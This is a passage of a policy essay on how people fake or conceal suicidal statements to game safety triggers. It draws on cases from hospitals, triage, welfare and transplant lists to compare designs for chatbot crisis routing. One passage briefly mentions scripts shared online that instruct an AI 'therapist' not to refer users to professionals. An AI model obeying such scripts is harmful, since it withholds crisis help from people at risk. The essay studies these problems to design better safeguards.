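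Zwick and colleagues advise clinicians to look for that need instead of arguing about the symptom. They recommend that clinicians avoid accusing the patient of lying, watch their own emotional reactions, ask for clarification rather than confront, and arrange security beforehand. They also recommend that clinicians explain which services they can realistically provide, and ask whether something else might be behind the visit, so that the patient can drop the story without losing face. Zwick and colleagues acknowledge that no trial has tested this advice. Their account of the Denver case doesn't mention anyone offering housing to the patient, who slept in emergency rooms.

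It did seem to work for Mr. L. When his brothers and sisters offered him temporary housing and money, his suicidal thoughts subsided. He still wanted to stay in the hospital to get glasses and dentures, but the doctors discharged him over his objections.

Appel proposes a larger version of the same idea, a safe and clean shelter beside the psychiatric emergency room. He points out that hospitals now give a $750 examination to a woman who wants a $5 sandwich. The shelter would reduce the gaming rent by improving the honest alternative. Suppose a night on the ward is worth 10 to a homeless man, the effort and discomfort of lying reduce that by 3, and the nearest shelter is worth 4. Lying leaves him 3 better off than going to the shelter. If the hospital opens a shelter worth 8 to him, lying leaves him 1 worse off, and nobody has to judge whether he is suicidal before giving him a place to sleep.

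A shelter would do less for people who want attention or treatment on the ward. If it filled up, it would also have to turn people away, and the incentive to lie would return. But admitting someone who only needs housing uses up a bed and can harm them. In *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission*, Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai (2026) point to the heart and metabolic side effects of antipsychotic drugs, which patients who feign psychosis may end up taking. They recommend combining housing support with psychological treatment and deciding on admission together with the patient. They also found that psychiatry still has no standard guidelines for assessing malingering.

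Appel suggests a central registry, and perhaps prosecution, for people who feign for worse reasons, such as dodging a court date or hiding from a loan shark. A registry might stop a known liar from trying the next hospital. But if one doctor wrongly labelled a patient as feigning, that patient would meet the same suspicion everywhere. Judging by who gets the label now, many of those patients would be Black, poor or homeless.

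## Surveys, interviews and records from services rationed by need

Hospital records mostly show which patients doctors suspected of faking illness. Surveys and interviews also reach people nobody suspected, some of whom explain why they changed what they said. Welfare, housing and transplant records cover many more people, and in several of these systems the staff did the gaming.

### What people admit to

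Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,003 people online for *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*. About a third (341) said they had feigned symptoms or an illness at some point, but the share varied widely between groups.

| Group | People surveyed | Said they had feigned |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 378 | 52% |
| University students | 415 | 30% |
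| Final-year psychology students | 122 | 15% |
| Forensic psychologists | 40 | 5% |
| Forensic physicians | 48 | 0% |

The overall figure of a third therefore depends on how many people of each kind answered. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers reached the general public by asking students to forward the survey to someone they knew. Members of the public were on average 12 years older than the students, so they had had more time to feign something. Professionals who assess feigning may also be less willing to admit having done it themselves.

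Smaller surveys in other countries also suggest that feigning is common. In a Swiss survey of 39 people, 41% said they had feigned symptoms, and in a German survey of 20 people, 73% had done so or knew someone who had. The figure from a Dutch survey of 404 people was 34%, but the Spanish paper describes this in one place as the share who had feigned and in another as the share who knew someone who had admitted it.

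When the Spanish researchers asked what people would feign if they had to, most chose headaches or other pain. About one in ten chose anxiety, a similar number chose depression, and fewer than 1% chose psychosis. More than half chose a symptom because it was easy to feign, and 37% because they had had it before. Many said they would avoid feigning cancer or anything a doctor could confirm with a test. Two-thirds thought it morally unacceptable to feign the illnesses they would avoid, and about half thought it difficult.

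Suicidal thoughts don't appear in the published lists of symptoms. They are as easy to claim as a headache, but people may think faking them is as wrong as faking cancer. If so, many people who would invent a headache to get a day off work would not invent suicidal thoughts to get a better answer.

Surveys like this can show that ordinary people feign, but not how often they would do so to set off a safety trigger. If the 52% of the public who had feigned each did so once in 20 years (about 1,040 weeks), about 0.05% of the public would feign something in a given week. If they each did so ten times, about 0.5% would. The first figure is a third of the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and the second is more than three times that share. Survey answers also depend on memory, honesty and whether people count exaggeration as feigning. Puente-López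 and colleagues warn against treating their results as true base rates.

### Forms that decide how soon a patient sees a doctor

British patients can ask their general practice for help by filling in an online form. A receptionist, another member of staff or a clinician reads it and decides how urgent the problem is. Patients submitted almost 6 million of these forms in July 2025, and all practices have had to offer them during opening hours since October 2025. Staff who sort the forms have to rely mostly on what the patient typed, much as a safety trigger does.

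In *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 21 patients with anxiety or depression and 20 practitioners in and around Bristol. Some patients said they used particular words or phrases to get seen sooner. One woman said she had to "bend" the system to make it work, and that she seemed to get an appointment when she wrote that she was having a hard time. Some practitioners said patients exaggerated their symptoms for the same reason.

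The woman may well have been having a hard time. If so, she gamed the form without faking anything, by learning which true statement worked. Another patient in the same state who doesn't know to write that sentence may wait longer.

Practitioners complained more often about too little information than about exaggeration. Most said sparse forms made it hard to judge urgency, and some feared they underestimated the risk as a result. Some patients held back because they didn't know whether a receptionist, a nurse or a doctor would read what they wrote. Others struggled to put their feelings into words. Staff in deprived areas were especially worried about people who couldn't read well or whose first language wasn't English.

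Archer and colleagues recommend that practices say who will read the form and when the patient will get a reply, add questions about risk, and keep other ways of asking for help. They did not test these changes. Their sample also left out people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, personality disorder or recent drug or alcohol misuse. These groups include many of the patients whom emergency doctors most often suspect.

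Patients may also exaggerate because an honest request no longer gets them an appointment. *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* (Atherton, Eccles and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight English practices that included interviews with 74 patients and 70 staff. Practices restricted advance booking because they had found that people who booked far ahead were more likely to miss their appointments. Requests for urgent appointments then rose, and some patients described exaggerating their symptoms to get one.

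The restriction had increased what patients could gain by exaggerating. Suppose a same-day appointment is worth 10 to a patient, one next week is worth 7, and exaggerating reduces the value of whatever the patient gets by 4. A patient who can book for next week ends up 1 worse off by exaggerating to be seen the same day, with 6 instead of 7. If the only alternative is no appointment, exaggerating leaves them 6 better off.

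Receptionists at these practices also bent the booking rules for patients who seemed vulnerable. One supervisor sometimes released an appointment after a colleague told her that a patient had been crying. This informal trigger may have been harder to game than a form, because crying convincingly is harder than typing a sentence. But it did not help equally distressed patients who stayed calm.

### Mistakes that look like gaming

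*Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021) draws on pre-pandemic interviews with 19 patients and 18 staff. It reports no deliberate gaming in either direction, but the forms still produced both kinds of error. At one practice, an automated tool raised safeguarding alerts about people who wrote in the middle of the night that they felt a bit low and who didn't want an appointment. Elsewhere, patients struggled to describe their problems in writing, partly because they didn't know who would read them.

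Unclear writing sometimes got a patient seen faster. One doctor offered a patient a next-day appointment because she couldn't understand the history in their email, then realised that other people might still be trying to get through by phone. *Barriers and Enablers in Implementing Electronic Consultations in Primary Care*, a review of earlier studies, reports that some staff thought patients used online forms to get face-to-face appointments sooner. Choosing the faster route isn't lying, though, and the staff's impressions don't show how many patients did it on purpose.

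Honest patients can overstate their symptoms too. One of the six nurses interviewed for *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden* (Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd, 2025) said that people with blocked noses often ticked "breathing difficulties". In another case, a nurse booked a same-day emergency appointment because of how a patient described abdominal pain, but the patient missed it and replied several days later. A service that treated such answers as lies would accuse people who had only understood the words differently.

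Some patients at South African emergency centres lied about their symptoms, according to *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*. They complained of collapse, chest pain or shortness of breath and got a yellow or orange rating instead of a green one, which often meant waiting many hours. The doctor would notice during the consultation that the complaint didn't fit, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue, so patients had almost nothing to lose if they were caught.

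### People who want a milder response

Some people inflate their answers at one point in an assessment and hide danger at another, depending on what they think each answer will lead to. *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions* (Dorata, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 young people about mental health assessments in the UK. One man scored every item on a questionnaire 10 because he thought a lower score would disqualify him from support. A woman lied about her risk because she expected the truth to get her admitted to hospital. Another participant said that people would deny self-harm face to face to avoid going to an emergency department.

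Some participants found it easier to speak on the phone, where they could hang up if they felt uncomfortable. Being able to end the conversation may therefore make people more willing to disclose danger. Other participants found the phone cold and wanted to see the person asking.

*Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) draws on the logs of a much larger group, 62,006 users of a Brazilian private hospital's self-triage app. Users chose one of 17 symptom pathways and answered questions, and the app then either offered a video consultation or told them to go to an emergency department. Users started another pathway after 66% of emergency recommendations, which they may not have wanted, compared with 9% of video consultation offers.

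These percentages are of completed pathways, not people, and one user went through 63 pathways in a session. The logs don't record motives, and some users may have had a second symptom or picked the wrong pathway at first. But the size of the difference suggests that many were looking for a route to the video consultation. Only about 9% went back to change an earlier answer, so most of those who wanted a different result started again with a different complaint.

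The app recommended the emergency department in 59% of completed pathways, so some users may have been right to doubt it. The doctors on the video calls provided a second check, and sent about one in seven of their patients on to an emergency department. Accorsi and colleagues didn't report what happened to users who switched pathways, so the danger of switching is unknown. The app had no pathway for mental health crises, but a chatbot user who dislikes a safety response can start again just as easily by opening a new chat and leaving out the sentence that triggered it.

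### Officials who changed a poverty score

Unlike in these examples, where people changed their own answers, local officials in Colombia appear to have changed answers for them. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed households for a census of the poor and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education and family structure. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people.

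At first, many people thought that an interview alone made them eligible, and some local politicians held more interviews around elections. Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. The number of families at each score then dropped abruptly at the limit of 47, with many more just below it than just above. Household surveys that offered no benefits showed no such drop, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

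Camacho and Conover also looked for places where an unusually high share of families had almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the answers, which suggests that the cheats changed the answers and let the software calculate a passing score. Some households also lied, for example by hiding possessions or borrowing children, but the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and politicians had more to gain from each extra vote.

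The central government had tried to prevent cheating by supplying the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities still processed the answers. Outside scrutiny may have helped, because the drop was smaller in places with higher newspaper readership and more community organisations. This evidence is only suggestive, since such places differ in other ways too. Colombia later introduced a second version of the census, and other researchers found that individuals manipulated it too.

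Households can cheat without the help of corrupt officials. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* studies a national welfare programme in the country of Georgia, where households manipulated their scores themselves. Those scores also bunched at the eligibility threshold.

### Caseworkers and the queue for housing

Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people get housing first. Its questions, mostly yes-or-no, cover health, drug use, time spent homeless, emergency visits and exploitation. In the widely used second version, single adults could score up to 17 points. The recommendation was permanent housing with support for a score of 8 or more, shorter-term help for 4 to 7, and no housing help for 3 or less.

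Caseworkers who knew these thresholds could coach clients, interpret an unclear answer generously or repeat the questionnaire after a low score. They were often trying to help someone they believed the score had underrated. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, so the size of the effect is unknown. People also had strong reasons to hide things that would have raised their scores, because the questions asked them to tell a near stranger about drugs, violence or sex work.

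The questionnaire had problems even when nobody was gaming it. Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) in real-world implementation*, found that scores were unreliable and didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Wilkey and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems*, found that white people were more likely than people of colour to score high enough for the most intensive help. A caseworker who raised a client's score may therefore have been correcting an error, but this gave clients without such a caseworker even lower priority.

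OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, announced in late 2020 that it would phase out the questionnaire. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had already replaced it that year with a model that ranks people using existing hospital, jail and other records. Clients and caseworkers cannot easily change these records in an interview. But someone who has avoided hospitals and public services has fewer records and may seem less at risk than they are.

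### Doctors and the transplant list

Until March 2002, a liver patient in the United States could move up the transplant list by being in intensive care. New rules then ranked most patients by a score called MELD, which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of death, and intensive care no longer counted. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that intensive care use fell most sharply after the change in areas with several transplant centres. This suggests that centres competing for organs had put some patients in intensive care to improve their place on the list.

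Blood tests are harder to exaggerate than a need for intensive care, but doctors can still misreport them. In 2012, investigators in Germany found that staff at several transplant centres had manipulated patient data, in some cases by falsely reporting dialysis, which raises a patient's MELD score. Germany responded with regular audits and made such falsification a crime. The number of people who donated organs after death fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, and many observers blamed the scandal. If they were right, some other patients lost their chance of a transplant because of the cheating.

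A new rule can also change which treatment patients get. In October 2018, the United States replaced the three urgency levels of its heart transplant list with six and gave high priority to patients on certain temporary pumps. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker et al., 2020) found that centres then listed more patients with balloon pumps, listed fewer on the drug infusions that had lost priority, and requested more exceptions to the rules. Some of the patients with balloon pumps surely needed them. But inserting a balloon pump into an artery carries risks, so demanding stronger proof of need can harm patients if doctors use the pump mainly to gain priority.

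### Ordeals in Indonesia and the United States

Field studies disagree about whether making a benefit burdensome to get keeps out the right people. Alatas and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, ran an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a cash programme for very poor families. In some villages, officials assessed households without waiting for applications, while in others people had to travel to a registration site and apply. Both groups faced the same asset test. Where people had to apply, the money went to poorer families, whose consumption was about a fifth lower than that of recipients in the other villages. Making the application harder, by moving the site further away or requiring both spouses to attend, brought no further improvement.

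In the United States, a larger burden had the opposite effect. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied closures of the local Social Security offices that help people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. For example, if 100 people used to apply and 50 of them qualified, 90 would apply after the closure and 42 would qualify, a loss of 10 applicants and 8 recipients. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education.

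One reason for the difference is that Indonesia combined its ordeal with a test of whether applicants were poor enough to qualify. Most villagers weren't, and Alatas and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these people not applying because they expected to fail. Suppose applying costs $2 and the benefit is worth $100. A family with a 1% chance of passing would lose $1 on average by applying, while a family with a 50% chance would gain $48. Without the test, both would gain $98, so the richer family would apply too.

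American disability benefits also have strict tests, but the office closures made applying harder, especially for genuine claimants. People who are ill or have little education find it harder to fill in a long medical application, and the offices had helped them do it. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys or a lack of information. Some claimants may have given up in the queue, while others may have applied without help and failed.

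The Indonesian burden was also small, and the villagers could walk or ride to a site and answer questions about their homes. A person in crisis is more like the American claimants. A chatbot that made users wait or fill in a form would also lack the Indonesian programme's main protection, because someone faking a crisis could do either and still expect to pass by typing the right words.

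## Designs for safety routing compared

Laws regulate part of how some chatbots respond to suicidal statements. Companies decide the rest, and their choices largely determine which users have a reason to pretend to be in danger or hide that they are.

### What American law requires

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of these laws cover chatbots that act like a person and keep up a relationship with the user. All twelve require companies to detect statements about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), general-purpose assistants may also fall under some of these laws, because California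 and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do.

People who fake a crisis gain almost nothing from a referral, and no state law requires companies to give people in crisis a better model. An incentive to fake a crisis therefore exists only where a company creates one.

The laws barely specify how to detect danger. New York's statute requires "reasonable efforts" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). California and Oregon require "evidence-based" methods, but Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Hanson adds that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

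Lawsuits may push companies towards a low threshold for referrals. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets someone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An unnecessary referral doesn't violate the law, but it can bother the person who gets it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, one user complains that hotline messages appeared when they were only writing about their own life, and made them more distressed. They wanted a way to turn the messages off.

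### The stronger model for everyone, or only for the danger

If every user gets the stronger model, nobody can get a better one by pretending to be in danger. This design can also help people who hide that they are in danger, because they get the stronger model without showing any sign of it. But the model still has to notice indirect hints. In one test that Hanson describes, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

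Suppose the stronger model costs an extra $0.05 per message. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Sending a million messages to the stronger model would cost an extra $50,000, or $100 for each of the 500 that contain such signs. Other users would get better answers too, so the safety benefit doesn't have to justify the whole expense.

A company could instead use the stronger model only for the part of the reply that concerns safety. If a user threatened to kill himself over a job application, as in the LessWrong example, the stronger model would respond to the threat and the usual model would write the application.

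Suppose the user isn't in danger and values an application written by the usual model at 6 and one written by the stronger model at 8. The effort and discomfort of adding the threat lower his total by 1. If the threat upgrades the whole reply, he ends up with 7, which is 1 more than if he hadn't lied. If it upgrades only the safety part, he ends up with 5, which is 1 less.

Some requests can't be split this way. If someone asks for a farewell note, or asks how many tablets they can safely take, the request itself may be dangerous, and the stronger model should handle all of it. The stronger model must also be able to stop the usual model from completing a dangerous task.

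Splitting the reply also means that a man who really is suicidal about his job prospects gets only an ordinary job application, when a better one might help him. The company can reduce this loss by offering everyone the stronger model for applications on the same terms. With the split, people who dislike being switched to another model would have less reason to leave out how they feel, because the model they chose would still answer the rest of the message.

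### Help that fakers don't want

A chatbot can also offer help that is useful only to someone in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz describe one example, a safety plan that a clinician and patient write together. It lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, and steps to keep lethal means out of reach. Working through such a plan would only delay someone who wanted help with code.

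Another example is a *warm handoff*, in which a provider connects someone directly to the next helper instead of giving them a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, recommends something similar in an interview with Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*. She wants chatbots to first judge how urgent the danger is. They could then offer to connect someone in acute crisis to 988, the American crisis line, and suggest ways to lower their stress during the call.

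Offering a call with a counsellor works best if users can decline and continue the conversation. Someone who only used a figure of speech will say no, which saves the counsellor's time. Someone who is afraid of the call can refuse it without having to deny that they are in danger.

Crisis lines also have to rely largely on what people tell them. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common approach called Question, Persuade, Refer. The helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it, without requiring proof at any step.

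If a crisis line's staff think the danger is imminent, they may call the police. This probably discourages some hoaxes, but it also discourages honest callers, especially those from minority groups at higher risk of police violence. A chatbot with the same policy would have the same problem.

A chatbot that connects users to a crisis line also sends it some false alarms and people faking a crisis. The handoffs save the chatbot company staff time, but the crisis line needs more counsellors. Whiteside argues that chatbot companies should put part of their funding into services such as 988 so that people are ready to take these handoffs.

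### Caps and repeated statements

Quotas work badly for emergencies, so a company should cap only the extra computing for ordinary tasks. Someone who claims an emergency every day would then always get the safety response, but once they reached the cap, they would stop getting extra computing for tasks like writing cover letters.

If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon's law requires the company's chatbot to provide further intervention based on clinical best practices.

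A California bill would instead require chatbots to suspend the conversation. Under the April 2026 version, as described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a chatbot would have to show crisis contacts and warn of a possible pause after a user's first credible statement about wanting to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

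The bill justifies a pause on the grounds that suicidal moments often involve rumination and that an interruption can make people less distressed and impulsive. It also forbids companies from calling the pause a punishment. But users would lose the conversation they came for, and they can see from the warning that they can keep it by not mentioning suicide again for three days. If they learn to do this, repeat mentions of suicide will become rarer, and regulators could wrongly conclude that users are recovering.

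An earlier version of the bill set the pause at 20 minutes. A pause that depends on a moderator could last much longer on a busy night, which would give people even more reason to say nothing.

### Earlier conversations as evidence

Saltz and Leibowicz report that past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, but that most AI systems lack access to this history. Stored notes, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries, can provide some of it and help a company distinguish a single false sentence from weeks of distress.

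Relying too much on a user's past conversations would fail people in crisis who have just opened an account. The company can avoid this by using that history only to strengthen its response. A new user who says they want to die would get the full safety response based on those words alone, and earlier conversations could alert the chatbot when a regular user only hints at danger. People faking a crisis could still get the safety response with one sentence, so this rule gives up some of the protection against gaming that history offers.

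The company also needs to keep track of risk throughout a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violated its safeguards.

Privacy laws limit how much of a user's history companies can use. Hanson notes that some states, including Washington, treat a conclusion about a user's mental state as protected health data. Some laws also let people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data. If people who use chatbots for mental health support withdraw consent, developers may have little data about the users they most need to understand.

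If users can delete their history, someone who wants to hide danger can erase the evidence, but people may also be more willing to speak honestly because they know they can take back what they said.

### Reviewers, relatives and the police

Human reviewers may notice context that a classifier misses. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations in which users were planning to harm others to a small trained team. The team could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police, but OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases at the time, citing users' privacy. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, OpenAI now says its alerts about teenagers in acute distress may, in rare cases, go to the police as well as to parents.

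This kind of attention may deter many fakers who only want a better essay, but people in despair often want to avoid it too.

China originally planned to go further, with a draft rule that would have required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that another person suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

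The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, don't require a takeover. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction. When users register, companies must ask for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation, such as an imminent suicide attempt, the company must intervene and promptly notify that contact. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), violations that harm someone's life or health can bring fines of about $15,000 to $30,000. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) provides a full Japanese translation of the rules.

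Calling a user's relative could save the user's life, but it could also endanger someone whose family is part of the problem, or the prospect of a call could lead them to keep quiet. In 2025, OpenAI was considering a voluntary version, in which users could choose a contact for ChatGPT to reach in severe cases. Users could agree to this while they were well, or refuse it and have no need to hide their feelings to prevent a call.

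### Secret and published triggers

Companies can't keep a trigger completely secret where the law requires disclosure. Gluck reports that California, Oregon and Washington require covered companies to publish details of their suicide-response protocols. In Washington, these details must include the safeguards used to detect suicidal statements. The requirements Gluck quotes don't specify whether a company has to reveal the exact score or phrases that set off its classifier.

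A company can explain what happens when a safety trigger fires, such as who reads the conversation and whether anyone calls the police, without revealing exactly how it detects danger.

Explaining the consequences can encourage people to speak up. Suppose help is worth 5 to a person in danger and a police visit is worth −40. If they think there is a 20% chance of a visit, speaking up is worth 5 − 8, or −3, so they say nothing. If the company can truthfully promise not to call the police, speaking up is worth 5.

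Revealing how the trigger works is riskier, as the Kenyan experiment suggests. Fakers could copy the phrases that set it off, and people in danger could avoid them. But secrecy doesn't stop people from looking for ways around a trigger. Whiteside says suicidal people share scripts online for creating an AI "therapist" and telling it not to refer them to professionals.

The three states also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they make. These counts don't show how many people were faking or how many real cases the chatbot missed. A company could report more referrals because its trigger had become less accurate.

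The table compares the designs based on these arguments. In the first column, the faker wants a better answer to an ordinary question.

| Design | Faker | Person who speaks openly | Person who hides danger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model for everyone | Gains nothing by lying | Gets a better reply | May get a better reply if the model notices hints | Computing for every message |
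| Stronger model only for safety | Gains nothing for the task | Gets a better safety reply and ordinary help with the task | Has less reason to hide if the usual model continues | Some computing for each flag |
| Help useful only in a crisis | Gets help they don't want | Gets suitable help | Has less reason to hide if they can decline | Computing or counsellors' time |
| Cap on escalations | Can gain only a few times | May run out of help if the cap covers crisis responses | Gets no help from the cap | Little; it saves computing |
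| Earlier conversations | Has to sustain the lie if history counts heavily | Gets a better-informed response, but may lose out if new | May be noticed, but has more reason to stay silent | Storage and loss of privacy |
| Human review | Risks discovery | May get better judgment but loses privacy | Has more reason to hide | Staff time |
| Secret trigger | Has to guess what works | Can't predict the consequences | May fear the worst | Loss of trust |
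| Published trigger | Can copy what works | Knows what to expect | May feel reassured, or learn what to avoid | More gaming |

A company can combine several of these designs. It could use the stronger model for the safety part of the reply, offer a counsellor whom the user can decline, and publish the consequences of a safety trigger. The stronger model could then help anyone who seems to need it, while counsellors would help only the people who accept the offer.

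### How much faking a company can afford

Suppose a trigger flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 are in crisis and 400 are faking. These numbers use the rate of faking from the earlier base-rate example.

If an escalation costs $0.05 in computing, serving everyone costs $50, or about $0.08 for each person in crisis, and $20 of that total goes to fakers. A test for feigning with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would exclude 320 fakers and save $16. It would also turn away 60 people in crisis, so tolerating the fakers is clearly better.

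If each escalation instead uses $25 of a counsellor's time, serving everyone costs $25,000, or about $42 for each person in crisis. The fakers account for $10,000 of that. They also lengthen the queue, which may matter more than the money.

Suppose the counsellors can see only 800 of the 1,000 people before the night ends. The table shows the average results if they see people in random order, refuse everyone who fails the test, or see those who fail only after everyone else.

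| Rule | People in crisis seen | Fakers seen | People in crisis not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no test | 480 | 320 | 120 |
| Refuse those who fail | 540 | 80 | 60 |
| See those who fail last | 568 | 232 | 32 |

Refusing people who fail the test halves the number of people in crisis who go without help. But if the counsellors could see more than 900 people, this rule would leave out more people in crisis than random order would. If they could see all 1,000, the only reason to refuse the 60 people the test wrongly rejected would be to save money.

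Seeing people who fail the test after everyone else works better than refusing them because it uses the time left over. It still makes some people in crisis wait longer, which can be dangerous. The example also assumes that the test costs nothing, takes no time and works as well in a chatbot as on paper. A less accurate test would justify being less strict.

False alarms from honest users could cost a company more than people who game the trigger. In the earlier example with a million messages, a very accurate classifier flagged about 10,500 messages to catch 495 that indicated suicidal thoughts. If the company escalated every flagged message at $0.05 each, it would spend about $1.06 for each of the 495 it caught. At $25 each, it would spend about $530. The company would need a cheap first step, such as a reply from the stronger model and an offer of human help, before it used a counsellor's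 time.

How strictly a system should screen users depends on how scarce the benefit is. If a faker uses only a few cents of computing, preventing that isn't worth even a small risk of turning away someone in danger. Stricter screening is easier to justify when counsellors are scarce, because a faker who takes the last available one can leave someone else without help.

### Does tolerance teach people to perform distress?

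One objection to tolerating fakers is that it rewards people for acting distressed, which a LessWrong commenter warned may harm their mental health. Whiteside warns that the brain can learn that suicidal thinking brings relief, which reinforces such thinking, and that chatbots are vulnerable to the same loop. Her warning is about people who really have suicidal thoughts, so it is not direct evidence about fakers, but it gives a company another reason not to reward people for sounding more desperate.

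The best reply is that strict rules can also lead people to perform distress, as they did with some English patients who couldn't get an ordinary appointment. The difference between what people get by sounding desperate and by asking plainly encourages them to do this. A company can reduce that difference by responding well to mild statements and offering the same extra computing to anyone who asks for it.

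This reply is weaker when the benefit is a counsellor's attention, because the company can't offer that to everyone who asks. Lonely users may still learn that talking about death gets them a person to talk to. The company could offer them other human contact, such as a peer support group, but it would probably still have to accept that some users will feign distress, or check claims more carefully.

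### Does secrecy deny people informed consent?

The other objection is that people can't consent to a safety response they don't know about. A user who writes about despair may think that only the chatbot will see the message, but the company could respond by saving a note, showing the conversation to a reviewer or calling a parent. Any of these could affect whether the user wants to write it.

A defender of secrecy can reply that people need to know the consequences to consent, but not every detail of the classifier. Banks, for example, can tell customers that they block suspicious payments without publishing the exact signs they look for. A chatbot company could explain what it does when it detects danger and keep its thresholds private.

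This is a good reply if what the trigger does is mild and users can correct mistakes. It is less convincing if an ordinary remark can lead to a call to someone's family, because users can't judge that risk without some idea of what prompts a call. In that case, the company should describe the kinds of statements that lead to a call, give examples of those that don't, and tell users when the trigger has fired.

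Being this open will make some people hide danger. But secrecy may keep them talking only until the first unexpected call. After that, they and anyone they tell about it will have a stronger reason to say nothing.
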